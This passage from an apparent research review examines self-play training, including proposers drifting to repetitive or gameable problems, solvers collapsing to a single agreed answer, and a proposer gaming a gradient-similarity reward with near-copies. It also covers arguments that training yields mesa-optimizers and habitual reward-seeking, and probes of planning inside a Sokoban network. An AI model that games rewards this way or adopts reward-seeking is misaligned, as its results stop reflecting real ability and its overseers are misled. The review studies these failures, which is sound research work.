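| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

A solver rewarded for agreement among its answers can score well by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. In the unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the solver's answers agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, and almost none were correct. All 16 answers then received the same reward, so the learning signal vanished.

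Checking the unfiltered answers against Python did not help either. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output no solver could reliably predict because it could change from one run to the next, for instance when a program printed the members of an unordered set.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than improving rewards. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because the filter also relies on Python, and the reward based on real outputs failed when those outputs were partly arbitrary. In the tiny language, where outputs are never arbitrary, the same reward prevented a collapse without the filter. A more surprising result is that agreement on filtered problems gave accuracy only 4 points lower than checking every answer.

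In a further test, Pu and colleagues let the filter admit some of the programs it should have rejected. Accuracy on the Python task was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of them, but 0.4% when it admitted 40%, even though the average over several kinds of test still looked normal. A warning sign appeared in the training data at just 5%, when the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy widened from 0.16 to 0.44.

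The exact thresholds may not be reliable. Admitting 5% of the bad programs from the start barely affected final accuracy, but admitting 5% only after step 150 cut it from 69% to 48% by step 500. It is hard to see why a later start would do more damage, so the results may vary considerably from run to run.

### Proposers that repeat themselves

Even valid problems stop helping if they are all alike. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) uses the term *curriculum collapse* for a proposer's drift towards a few familiar types of problem that reliably earn a reward. R-Zero's penalty for repeated wording doesn't prevent this, because a problem about two trains and another about two cyclists may share few words but need the same equation. The penalty also compares problems only within a batch, so the proposer can return to the same idea in the next batch.

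Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of this loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording hardly changed, so they would not have revealed it on their own. R-Zero's filter rejects problems that score above 0.7 as too easy. The average score of the 4-billion-parameter model's problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86, and most had become too easy to use. By the fifth round, only 510 of the larger model's roughly 8,000 problems passed the filter, and another language model judged that 163 of those had correct answers.

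Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments available to the proposer, with a new selection for each batch. The proposer can't keep reusing the same template if some of the words in it are often blocked. With 25% blocked, 1,408 of the larger model's problems passed the filter in the fifth round, and 325 of those had correct answers.

The larger model's final average rose from 39.4% to 43.8%. Most of the gain came from competition problems, where scores varied a lot between runs. The model did slightly worse on one broad mathematics test. Blocking 25% lowered the smaller model's average from 38.3% to 36.5%, whereas blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%.

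To test whether the problems themselves had improved, Dineen and colleagues took the final problem sets from the larger models and kept only the problems whose answers another model confirmed. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on problems written under vocabulary dropout reached 41.3%, and the one trained on ordinary problems reached 38.2%. This is better evidence that variety helps, because both sets had passed the same check.

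Mishra's method, Prism, rewards neglected topics directly. It sorts about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning, then assigns each new problem to the nearest group. Prism multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by 1 + 5e^(−r), where r is the group's recent use divided by the average. The multiplier is 6 for an unused group, about 2.8 for a group with average use, and about 1.7 for a group used twice as often as average. A problem that is far too easy or too hard still earns nothing.

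Prism beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on one set of competition problems and by 3.68 on a set of university-level ones. But it depends on a human-written collection to define the topics, so it does not show that a proposer can keep producing varied problems without outside help.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

A proposer can also keep producing problems that are new, solvable and suitably difficult but useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in unusually long training runs on mathematical proofs. The models wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 fixed target theorems as possible. For each unproved target, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for practice.

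When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it increasingly wrote long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. The solver could prove many of the proposer's theorems, so it had more usable practice problems than before, but it proved fewer of the targets.

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the *Guide*, in which a copy of the original model scores each practice theorem for clarity and relevance to the target. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by its reward for difficulty. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is small, but somewhat larger than the 1.1-point change in the prediction when the researchers left out some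 of the data.

They also tried leaving the proposer untrained, which avoids the drift. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem this proposer wrote, leaving fewer useful problems to practice on. Absolute Zero lost little performance without proposer training, but its runs were much shorter. Its proposer also shared a network with the solver, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned.

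*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards useful problems more directly, by comparing the gradient from a proposed problem with the gradient from a set of reference problems. A *gradient* gives the direction in which a network's parameters would change in response to an example. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if both would change the solver in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. The proposer can earn this reward only for problems that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

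In one test, the model wrote and solved coding tasks while 32 mathematics problems served as the reference. Averaged over three runs, CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than training with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. In the same comparison, a single run with no reward for the proposer did about as well on mathematics as training with Absolute Zero's reward.

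In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments, the proposer wrote each new theorem from one that the solver had already proved, and the proof of the original theorem supplied the reference gradient. The proposer could therefore match the gradient easily by copying the original and changing the names. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies.

CompassPlay cut copying to below 0.5% by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original. It then needed 40% less computing time to prove as many targets as training with a difficulty reward had proved in 150 rounds. After 150 rounds, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 targets and the difficulty reward method 2,010, but each method was run only once, so it is not clear that CompassPlay raised the limit.

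### A solver that stops varying its attempts

Even a good proposer needs a solver whose attempts at a problem vary. If the solver writes the same proof every time, no problem can produce both successes and failures.

Researchers track this through *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes successful responses more likely and the rest less likely. Bailey and colleagues first trained their solver with CISPO, a method that scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Entropy collapsed, and success rates clustered at 0 and 1. The proposer received almost no reward, so it did not learn either, and self-play did no better than training the solver with CISPO on the targets alone.

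They then switched to a method that learns only from successful proofs, and only on problems where at most half the attempts succeed. The solver no longer sharpened its responses to problems it could mostly solve, and its entropy stayed stable. The proposer learned to write theorems with a range of success rates, and those theorems seem to have helped keep the solver's attempts varied.

With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had more than a thousand attempts at many targets, while the larger one had four at each. Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved in 4 million attempts. This is a better test, though self-play used about 8 million attempts in all.

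### Searching the space of programs

All these systems begin with a model already trained on human text, but *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two random networks. The *generator* writes short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, images and sound. The *learner* practises predicting the next byte. The program's output supplies the right answer, so the learner needs no separate checker.

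A generator rewarded for difficulty can produce random bytes, which are as difficult as possible but contain nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead base the reward on how well the learner's gradient on a new sequence lines up with the change in its parameters over the second half of training so far. The gradient is close to zero for a sequence the learner has mastered. It can be large for random bytes, but it shouldn't line up with the parameter change. The generator gets the highest reward for unfamiliar sequences that extend patterns the learner has begun to pick up.

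They tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without training it on any of them. They measured its *loss*, which is lower when it predicts each byte more accurately, and fitted the results to

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, E is the level below which the loss would never fall, and A and α are constants. If α were 0.1, ten times as much computation would remove about 21% of the loss above E. The fitted values of α were similar for most kinds of data, with DNA as the exception, and comparable to those from training directly on natural data.

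A similar α means that the loss falls at a similar rate, but not necessarily to a similar level. The learner was never trained on English or facts about the world, so what transfers must be more abstract, such as detecting repeated or nested patterns. It also learned to do some unfamiliar tasks from examples in its input. Natural data played a small part, because the researchers used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

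The experiment also compares an adaptive curriculum with a fixed broad distribution. When Cowsik and colleagues drew programs at random from the same language, favouring short ones, the loss fell much more slowly. The supply was endless and could in principle include any pattern, but useful programs are presumably rare among random ones. A better fixed distribution can narrow the gap for some kinds of data. Sequences generated from random grammars helped a great deal with text and similar data, though less consistently with images and sound.

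### What lasting pressure requires

A reliable checker seems to be the most basic requirement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that systems improve themselves most where checking is most reliable. Formal proof checkers rank highest, and a model's judgement of its own work ranks lowest. Self-play is therefore likely to last longest in mathematics and programming, which are only part of what a general agent has to do.

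Problems can stop being useful even when they are checked reliably. In the best filtered run by Pu and colleagues, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly until step 440 as it reused stored problems, and then stopped improving. By the end of a similar filtered run, fewer than 1% of newly proposed problems were entering the training pool, mainly because the rest were the wrong difficulty for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

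Researchers can also reward features that make problems instructive in a particular field. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn practical decisions, such as how to schedule deliveries, into equations that standard software can solve. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems whose constraints interact, and the researchers update the target as the solver improves. This worked better than a reward based on the solver's success rate, but it required people to decide in advance what makes a problem of this kind instructive.

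Bailey and colleagues built the longest-running system here, which combined a strict proof checker, a Guide that kept the practice theorems relevant, and a solver whose attempts stayed varied. It was still proving new targets after 200 rounds, but the fitted curve levels off with about a third of the targets unproved. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest targets to require a Guide that also learns, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves.

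## Arguments that harder and more varied tasks favour planning

The argument that hard and varied tasks push agents towards planning is largely theoretical, because we can't tell from scores whether an agent is planning. A model that keeps proving harder theorems may be planning its proofs, or it may have learned many tricks.

The best-known version comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They write about *search*, which means going through options to find the one that scores best on some objective. Planning is search over courses of action. They call a trained network that searches internally a *mesa-optimizer*. Good results alone don't make something a mesa-optimizer. For example, a bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching.

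### Training time and run time

Performing a task well requires a certain amount of selection among possible options. Hubinger and colleagues measure this amount in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The training algorithm can do this selection in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can do it at run time by searching for a good action.

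Training has to spread its work over all the tasks the agent may meet, while a search can go entirely into the task at hand. To show the effect, Hubinger and colleagues imagine N tasks that each need a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on producing a network that can search, and the network then adds x bits of its own on every task. The rest of the training goes into heuristics, divided equally among the tasks. Each task receives

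(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and they assume that training arrives at whatever x makes this total largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and training can either put them all into heuristics or put 400 of them into a search that adds 20 bits per task.

| Number of tasks, N | Bits per task, heuristics only | Bits per task, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 140 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.6 |

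The two options are equal at N = f(x)/x, which here is 400/20, or 20 tasks, and does not depend on P. Extra training on the same tasks raises both columns by the same amount, so it never makes search the better option if the original budget was already large enough for search. In this model, prolonged training favours planning only when it introduces new kinds of task or when the original budget was too small. Self-play and adaptive curricula can introduce new tasks, but so can a fixed, broad distribution.

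Hubinger and colleagues admit that this is a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is that no heuristic helps with more than one task. Following the wall works in every maze with connected walls, so a million such mazes count as a single task, and the agent doesn't need to search. N is the number of different policies the tasks require, which can be far smaller than the number of tasks.

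The formula also leaves out how training gets from one kind of network to another. Training improves a network in small steps, but a partial search algorithm may be no more useful than none. In the paper's terminology, search is *reachable* only if performance more or less keeps rising along some path to it.

Noughts and crosses needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess and Go are far more complex, and Hubinger and colleagues think that a network without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one to play them well with a realistic amount of computing power. AlphaZero's built-in search may have reduced the benefit of its network learning another.

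### Compression

Training also tends to favour simple policies. Suppose the route through a long maze passes 1,000 junctions, with two possible turns at each. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, and a maze twice as long needs a list twice as long. A program that can solve any maze stays the same length. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if training strongly favours short descriptions, it could produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze. On this argument, the tasks must be complicated enough but need not be varied.

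Tasks that involve people may favour search too. People plan, so an agent that has to predict them needs some way to represent plans, which it could reuse to make its own. Self-play might have a similar effect, but only once the agent has started to plan, because its opponent is a copy of itself.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that the compression argument ignores how long a program takes to run. The shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it at random until it is in order, but this would take far too long on all but the shortest lists.

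A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. In Vendrov's illustration, it gets 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If it uses these to compare options, it can't use them for better heuristics. Vendrov therefore thinks a trained network may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". For example, AlphaStar plays a complex strategy game extremely well, but Vendrov thinks it very likely doesn't evaluate many possible actions before each move.

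Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance during training. Vendrov allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Heuristics help little there, so search takes hardly any more computation than the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favour search. An adaptive curriculum might move training towards such tasks by removing the ones that the agent can solve with shortcuts.

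### General-purpose search

Much of this disagreement was about what search looks like. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth (2022) argued that people had been picturing only its crudest form, which lists whole plans and rejects the bad ones.

Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks at their calendar first, because free time is scarcer than shops. They schedule the trip for the end of the day, since frozen food has to go straight home. Then they pick a shop near wherever they will be. Each step rules out a huge number of plans that they never have to consider individually.

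Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a wide class and returns a plan for solving it. Such a process can find its own heuristics by *relaxation*, solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. For instance, a driver can ignore the road network and use straight-line distance to the destination as a rough guide to which roads look promising. This heuristic works for most destinations, so a planner can keep using it when its goal changes.

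Heuristics and planning overlap, because a good planner relies on heuristics to decide which futures to consider. The disagreement is about whether a network has only rules that map situations to actions, or also a process that uses rules to compare possible futures.

Wentworth expects such a process to appear in trained networks, for reasons that build on the compression argument. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more of the possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find one. Varied tasks require general abilities, and a few general components need fewer parameters than many specialised ones. Search also breaks problems into smaller problems, and a network can save parameters by handling them all with one process that accepts different goals.

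In the comments, Vendrov said that the existence of general ways to find heuristics was a strong argument for expecting networks to learn something like A*. A* is a standard route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which paths to explore first. The argument substantially changed Vendrov's expectations, despite the computation required.

Vendrov conceded that breaking problems into smaller ones favours search, but only in *recurrent* networks, which can run their results through the same layers again. Transformers, the usual design for language models, don't do this within a single pass. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument, arguing that training favours networks with small parameter values, which don't necessarily have short descriptions. If training favoured short descriptions, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a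 factor of 10 to 100, but they managed a factor of only about 2 before performance fell sharply.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a factor of 2 already implies a lot of freedom in the parameters. Bushnaq also had preliminary mathematics suggesting that a preference for small values and a preference for simplicity may be nearly the same, but the exchange did not settle the matter.

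The point about transformers is somewhat weaker now that many language models write out long reasoning before they answer. Each word they write becomes input for the next, which gives them more steps and a place to store intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues had listed this as a condition that favours search. Penalties on response length reduce this effect.

### The hard paths hypothesis

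Even if general planning would earn the most reward, training may never produce it. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) separates two properties of a training environment: how far a generally intelligent agent would outperform others in it, and how directly small improvements lead to such an agent. The *easy paths hypothesis* is that many environments lead training to general intelligence, while the *hard paths hypothesis*, which Ngo finds plausible, is that few do.

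Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI. Researchers once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but in each case they built a program that was good at only that game. The hide-and-seek agents fit this pattern because their skills also stayed narrow.

Nobody designed the savanna to produce general intelligence, but the fact that humans evolved there doesn't show that suitable environments are common. Intelligent observers can only arise in an environment that produces them, so they will always find that theirs was suitable, however rare such environments are. Ngo also imagines giving other species brains with as many neurons as a human's, with no added weight or energy use, and letting them evolve for a hundred million years. Ngo expects that most would still not learn advanced mathematics, perhaps because they live alone or have no limbs for handling complex tools.

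A commenter objected that a lack of good environments was not holding researchers back. The commenter argued that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that there were still plenty of video games no program could play well. Ngo replied that the important question was whether better environments would speed up progress, and that the post was mainly about the coming decades. Laboratories' spending on training environments suggests that they now also believe better environments would speed up progress.

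Ngo also agreed in the comments that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than the post had assumed. Language models have since become far more general than any game-playing program, which counts further against the hard paths hypothesis, at least for training that starts from human text. Self-play from random networks has no human text to learn from. The hypothesis is also about general intelligence, which includes more than planning, and an agent could learn to plan very well in Go without learning to plan in any other setting.

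### What a capable agent must know

Planning requires a world model, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently capable agents have one in a certain sense. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not act randomly.

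Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the *depth* of the goal. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Then an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

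|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least 80% of the best possible chance, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.035 for depth 501. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible chance on goals up to depth 401 still gives an error of at most 0.11. Succeeding even occasionally at very long tasks therefore requires accurate knowledge of the environment.

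In the proof, an observer estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch 35% of the time. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet either by turning left and then having the hatch open at most k times in 20 pulls, or by turning right and then having it open more than k times. A perfect agent turns right when k is 6, because more than six openings is the likelier result, and left when k is 7. Because the agent switches at 7, the observer estimates the probability as 7/20, or 0.35.

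The agent needs to be good at only a small set of such goals, but it does have to be good at goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about P.

A simplified version of the method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. As the agents became able to handle longer goals, the average error of the estimates still fell at about the rate in the formula.

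Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose its actions partly at random, and it may see only part of the state, or none of it. In return δ has to be below 1/2. An agent that turned left or right on the toss of a coin would achieve at least half the best possible chance in the example with the hatch, and its choices would reveal nothing. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the new limit on the error is

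√( 2P(1 − P)L/n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

With P at 0.5, δ at 0.2 and goals of depth 101, this comes to 0.13. The original theorem gives 0.08 at the same depth for agents that don't act randomly.

Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't act randomly, an observer needs only much simpler goals, with just two sequences to choose from. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

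### A world model without planning

In these theorems, an agent has a world model if an observer can work out the environment's probabilities from its choices. The agent itself need not use such a model to make predictions. For example, it could look up its actions in an enormous table, made by someone else, that lists the best action for every goal and situation. This agent would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover the probabilities from its choices, but it would never compare possible futures. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem, which proves that the policy encodes a world model, doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

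In Cifuentes's proof, an agent that can't see the full state can do as well as possible on the test goals by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random. There is no time limit and every state can be reached, so an agent moving at random will eventually pull the lever 20 times. It only needs to know which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

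The table would be impossibly large in any complicated environment, so the compression argument applies again. A network too small to store all the answers has to compute some of them. The theorems make planning in capable agents more plausible by showing that these agents have the knowledge planning requires, but inferring that they use it to plan still relies on the disputed claims about compression and compute requirements.

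They also don't refer to how the agent learned. An agent trained on random tasks from a fixed broad distribution would have as accurate a world model as one trained with an adaptive curriculum, if the two were equally capable.

### How many environments a general pattern needs

*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how a general way of thinking might displace task-specific skills. Its example is *reward-seeking*, in which a language model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. Much of the analysis would also apply to other patterns that help on enough training tasks, and planning could be one of them.

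In each environment, the language model uses the pattern in a share q of its attempts. It earns an average reward of S in those attempts and L in the others, where it relies on local skills. Its overall average is

q × S + (1 − q) × L

If S is greater than L, training raises q. Practice also improves both S and L, and each improves faster when more attempts use it. What the language model learns in one environment partly carries over to the others.

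At the start q is tiny, so nearly all the practice goes to local skills. If these skills reach full reward before q has grown much, the general pattern no longer has an advantage and q stops rising. Reward saturation then leaves the language model permanently reliant on its local skills.

Adding environments speeds up the learning of skills that transfer between them. Suppose practice in one environment brings a tenth of the benefit in every other. With 101 environments, a skill that transfers improves 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast as it would in one, while a skill that doesn't transfer improves no faster. If a general pattern transfers well, gives better results at the start, and competes with local skills that hardly transfer, it takes over once the number of environments exceeds a critical value. This value grows roughly as a power of the pattern's rarity at the start.

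Simulations with environments of varying similarity gave the same kind of result, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The result depends mostly on those conditions, and planning might not meet them early in training, when a poor world model would make plans work worse than a simple rule.

The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that every attempt either uses the pattern or doesn't, and that getting better at a task without the pattern does nothing to improve results with it. A commenter pointed out that the model includes no extra penalty for the general pattern, the same omission Vendrov criticised in the compression argument. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously and proposes experiments on small sets of environments to check whether real language models behave this way.

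Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also illustrates that strategies a model happens to try early get more practice and can crowd out others, even when the reward doesn't favour one way of thinking over another.

*Physics of RL* varies the number of environments and trains on all of them at once. It also tests a curriculum of increasingly difficult environments, with much the same results. Neither set-up adapts the tasks to the agent, so the critical number is evidence about variety rather than adaptation.

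### What a search for failures could add

A fixed broad distribution can supply variety, difficulty and long tasks, but it doesn't shift towards the tasks an agent fails. For example, a rule of thumb that fails on one random maze in 1,000 earns an average reward of 0.999, while a planner that never fails earns 1. If a task-setter finds the mazes on which the rule fails and makes them half of the training set, the rule's average reward falls to 0.5 and the planner's stays at 1, so the difference between them becomes 500 times as large.

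Random mazes would also eventually lead training to favour the planner, since the rule would fail on about 1,000 in every million. If the rule failed on only one maze in a billion, random mazes would probably never have this effect, and only a task-setter that looked for failures would. KataGo's way of judging groups of stones, which failed on large rings, may have been a rule like this.

In a related argument, Thane Ruthenis commented on Wentworth's post that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they can't have memorised a response. If failure is fatal, this directly pressures them to develop general abilities, and the pressure is even stronger when whole environments are new. Wentworth agreed that his post had left out this important point. Random generation can also produce novelty, but an adaptive task-setter can concentrate on new situations where the agent's current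 rules fail.

The agent can learn from a task it usually fails only if some of its attempts succeed. If it never plans, it fails every attempt at the difficult maze and gets no learning signal. If it plans in 1% of its attempts, and those succeed, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one success for training to reinforce. A task-setter that selects by regret would choose this maze, but one that selects by variance would pass over it until the agent planned more often.

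In the terms of *Physics of RL*, such a task-setter could also prolong the race between local skills and general patterns. It would replace an environment when local skills approached full reward there. Those skills would be of little use in the new environment, but a general pattern would carry over and so keep its advantage for longer.

### A task-setter with a narrow range

A task-setter can only find failures among the tasks it can set. If every maze it can build has connected walls, following the wall always works, so no maze it sets will distinguish this rule from planning. Even if the mazes kept getting larger and the agent kept improving in other ways, such as speed, following the wall would still succeed as often as planning. XLand's generator could set a far wider range of tasks, but disturbing objects until the goal was met may still have been good enough for many of them.

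The opponent limits self-play because it tends to share the agent's blind spots. Exposing KataGo's weakness, for example, took a dedicated adversary rather than another copy of KataGo. A proposer that falls back on familiar types of problem is limited in a similar way.

### A learner that gathers more heuristics

Suppose the task-setter has no such limits and finds one failure after another. The agent can still respond to each with another special rule. In the units of the earlier example, suppose a special rule takes 10 bits and a general search takes 400. After 40 failures, the special rules take as many bits as the search would have, and an engineer who had foreseen this would have built the search at the start. But training responds only to the current failure. At the forty-first, another special rule still needs only 10 more bits, while a search needs 400, so training may go on adding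 special rules indefinitely.

KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence look much like this, since each fix left it open to new versions of the same attack.

The outcome could be different if the network ran out of capacity. New rules would then overwrite old ones, the old failures would return, and a compact method that covered all the cases would have an advantage. This might take a long time, because modern networks can hold a very large number of rules. The outcome could also be different if planning helped gradually. Looking one step ahead might avoid some failures, looking two steps ahead might avoid more, and training could then reach each improvement about as easily as another special rule.

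Adaptive selection could favour planning by making special-purpose rules less rewarding. In a fixed broad distribution, a rule that solves 1% of the mazes keeps earning reward on them throughout training. A task-setter that retires mastered tasks removes this reward, and the remaining tasks share fewer features that existing rules could exploit. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, this raises N, the number of different policies the agent needs, even if the generator and the total number of tasks stay the same.

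A direct test would train two networks on mazes from the same pool, one on mazes chosen at random and the other on mazes chosen by a task-setter that looks for failures. Researchers would then test both networks on mazes where every known shortcut fails, and check inside each network for signs that it works out a route before it moves.

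## Planning found inside trained networks

Researchers can already do the second part of that experiment, looking inside a network for a route it has worked out. The clearest results come from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where a network learned to plan without an adaptive curriculum.

### How to look for a plan

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, as it turns observations into an action. If the network plans, some of these numbers should describe what it will do several steps later. Researchers test for this with a *probe*, a very simple model that they train to predict a future event, such as the agent's route, from the activations. The probe might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations, so they compare it with a probe trained only on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network.

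A probe can show that the activations contain information about the future, but not that the network uses it. Researchers therefore also *intervene* by changing the activations that seem to hold the plan and checking whether the agent follows the new plan.

A third test gives the agent extra time before it has to act. A planner can use the time to improve its plan, while a simple heuristic gains nothing. Improvement with extra time is weaker evidence of planning by itself, because a heuristic that works in several stages could also benefit.

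### Plans in a Sokoban network

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a network for the game with three layers that each run three times before every move. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square. The network learned from rewards and had no built-in search procedure or component for predicting the effects of its moves.

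Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. For example, when they made the trained agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. By this definition, an agent can plan without a separate world model, as long as it can predict consequences somehow.

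For each square of the board, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of four directions or "never". Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give all five answers equal weight, so a probe can't do well by always predicting "never".

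For box pushes, the probes scored between 0.87 and 0.93, depending on the layer, while a probe given only the contents of the square scored 0.25. A single square contains little information, so a fairer comparison gives both kinds of probe the eight surrounding squares too. The best score was then 0.95, compared with 0.52 for the raw board.

Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's next ten actions, in order, from the network's activations. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the raw board, so the network seems to store its plan as directions tied to places on the board rather than as a list of moves.

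For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the longer one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar size.

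| Layer changed | Agent walks the longer route | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes a box the longer way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' patterns worked far more reliably than the random ones. The random patterns did sometimes work, and their success varied enormously from one pattern to the next, so disturbing the network can be enough to send the agent on a detour.

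Extra time before moving improved the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which let its layers run 15 more times, and the plan decoded by the probes predicted the agent's later actions more and more accurately. They also built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target straight away earns a reward but blocks the corridor, which is the only way to another box. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once, and most of them when it had extra time. Writing part of the correct plan into its activations could also let it solve them without the extra time.

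The agent also seems to have learned to take extra time to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the agent "paces" before committing to a push, and that its plan changes faster while it paces.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's parameters. They found that individual numbers in the memory stand for directions of movement. A high value for "right" on a square means that the agent will push a box right when the box gets there. The network builds a route in roughly these steps:

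1. It marks a few possible pushes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prefers to go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from going through them.
4. The negative values spread back along a path that has reached a dead end and weaken it, so that another path can take over.
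5. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To check the fourth step, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative values at a wall to be positive. The network then planned a route through the wall instead of backtracking.

The agent's memory has 96 channels, and the researchers identified 59 as holding parts of paths. When they erased what those 59 had stored from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

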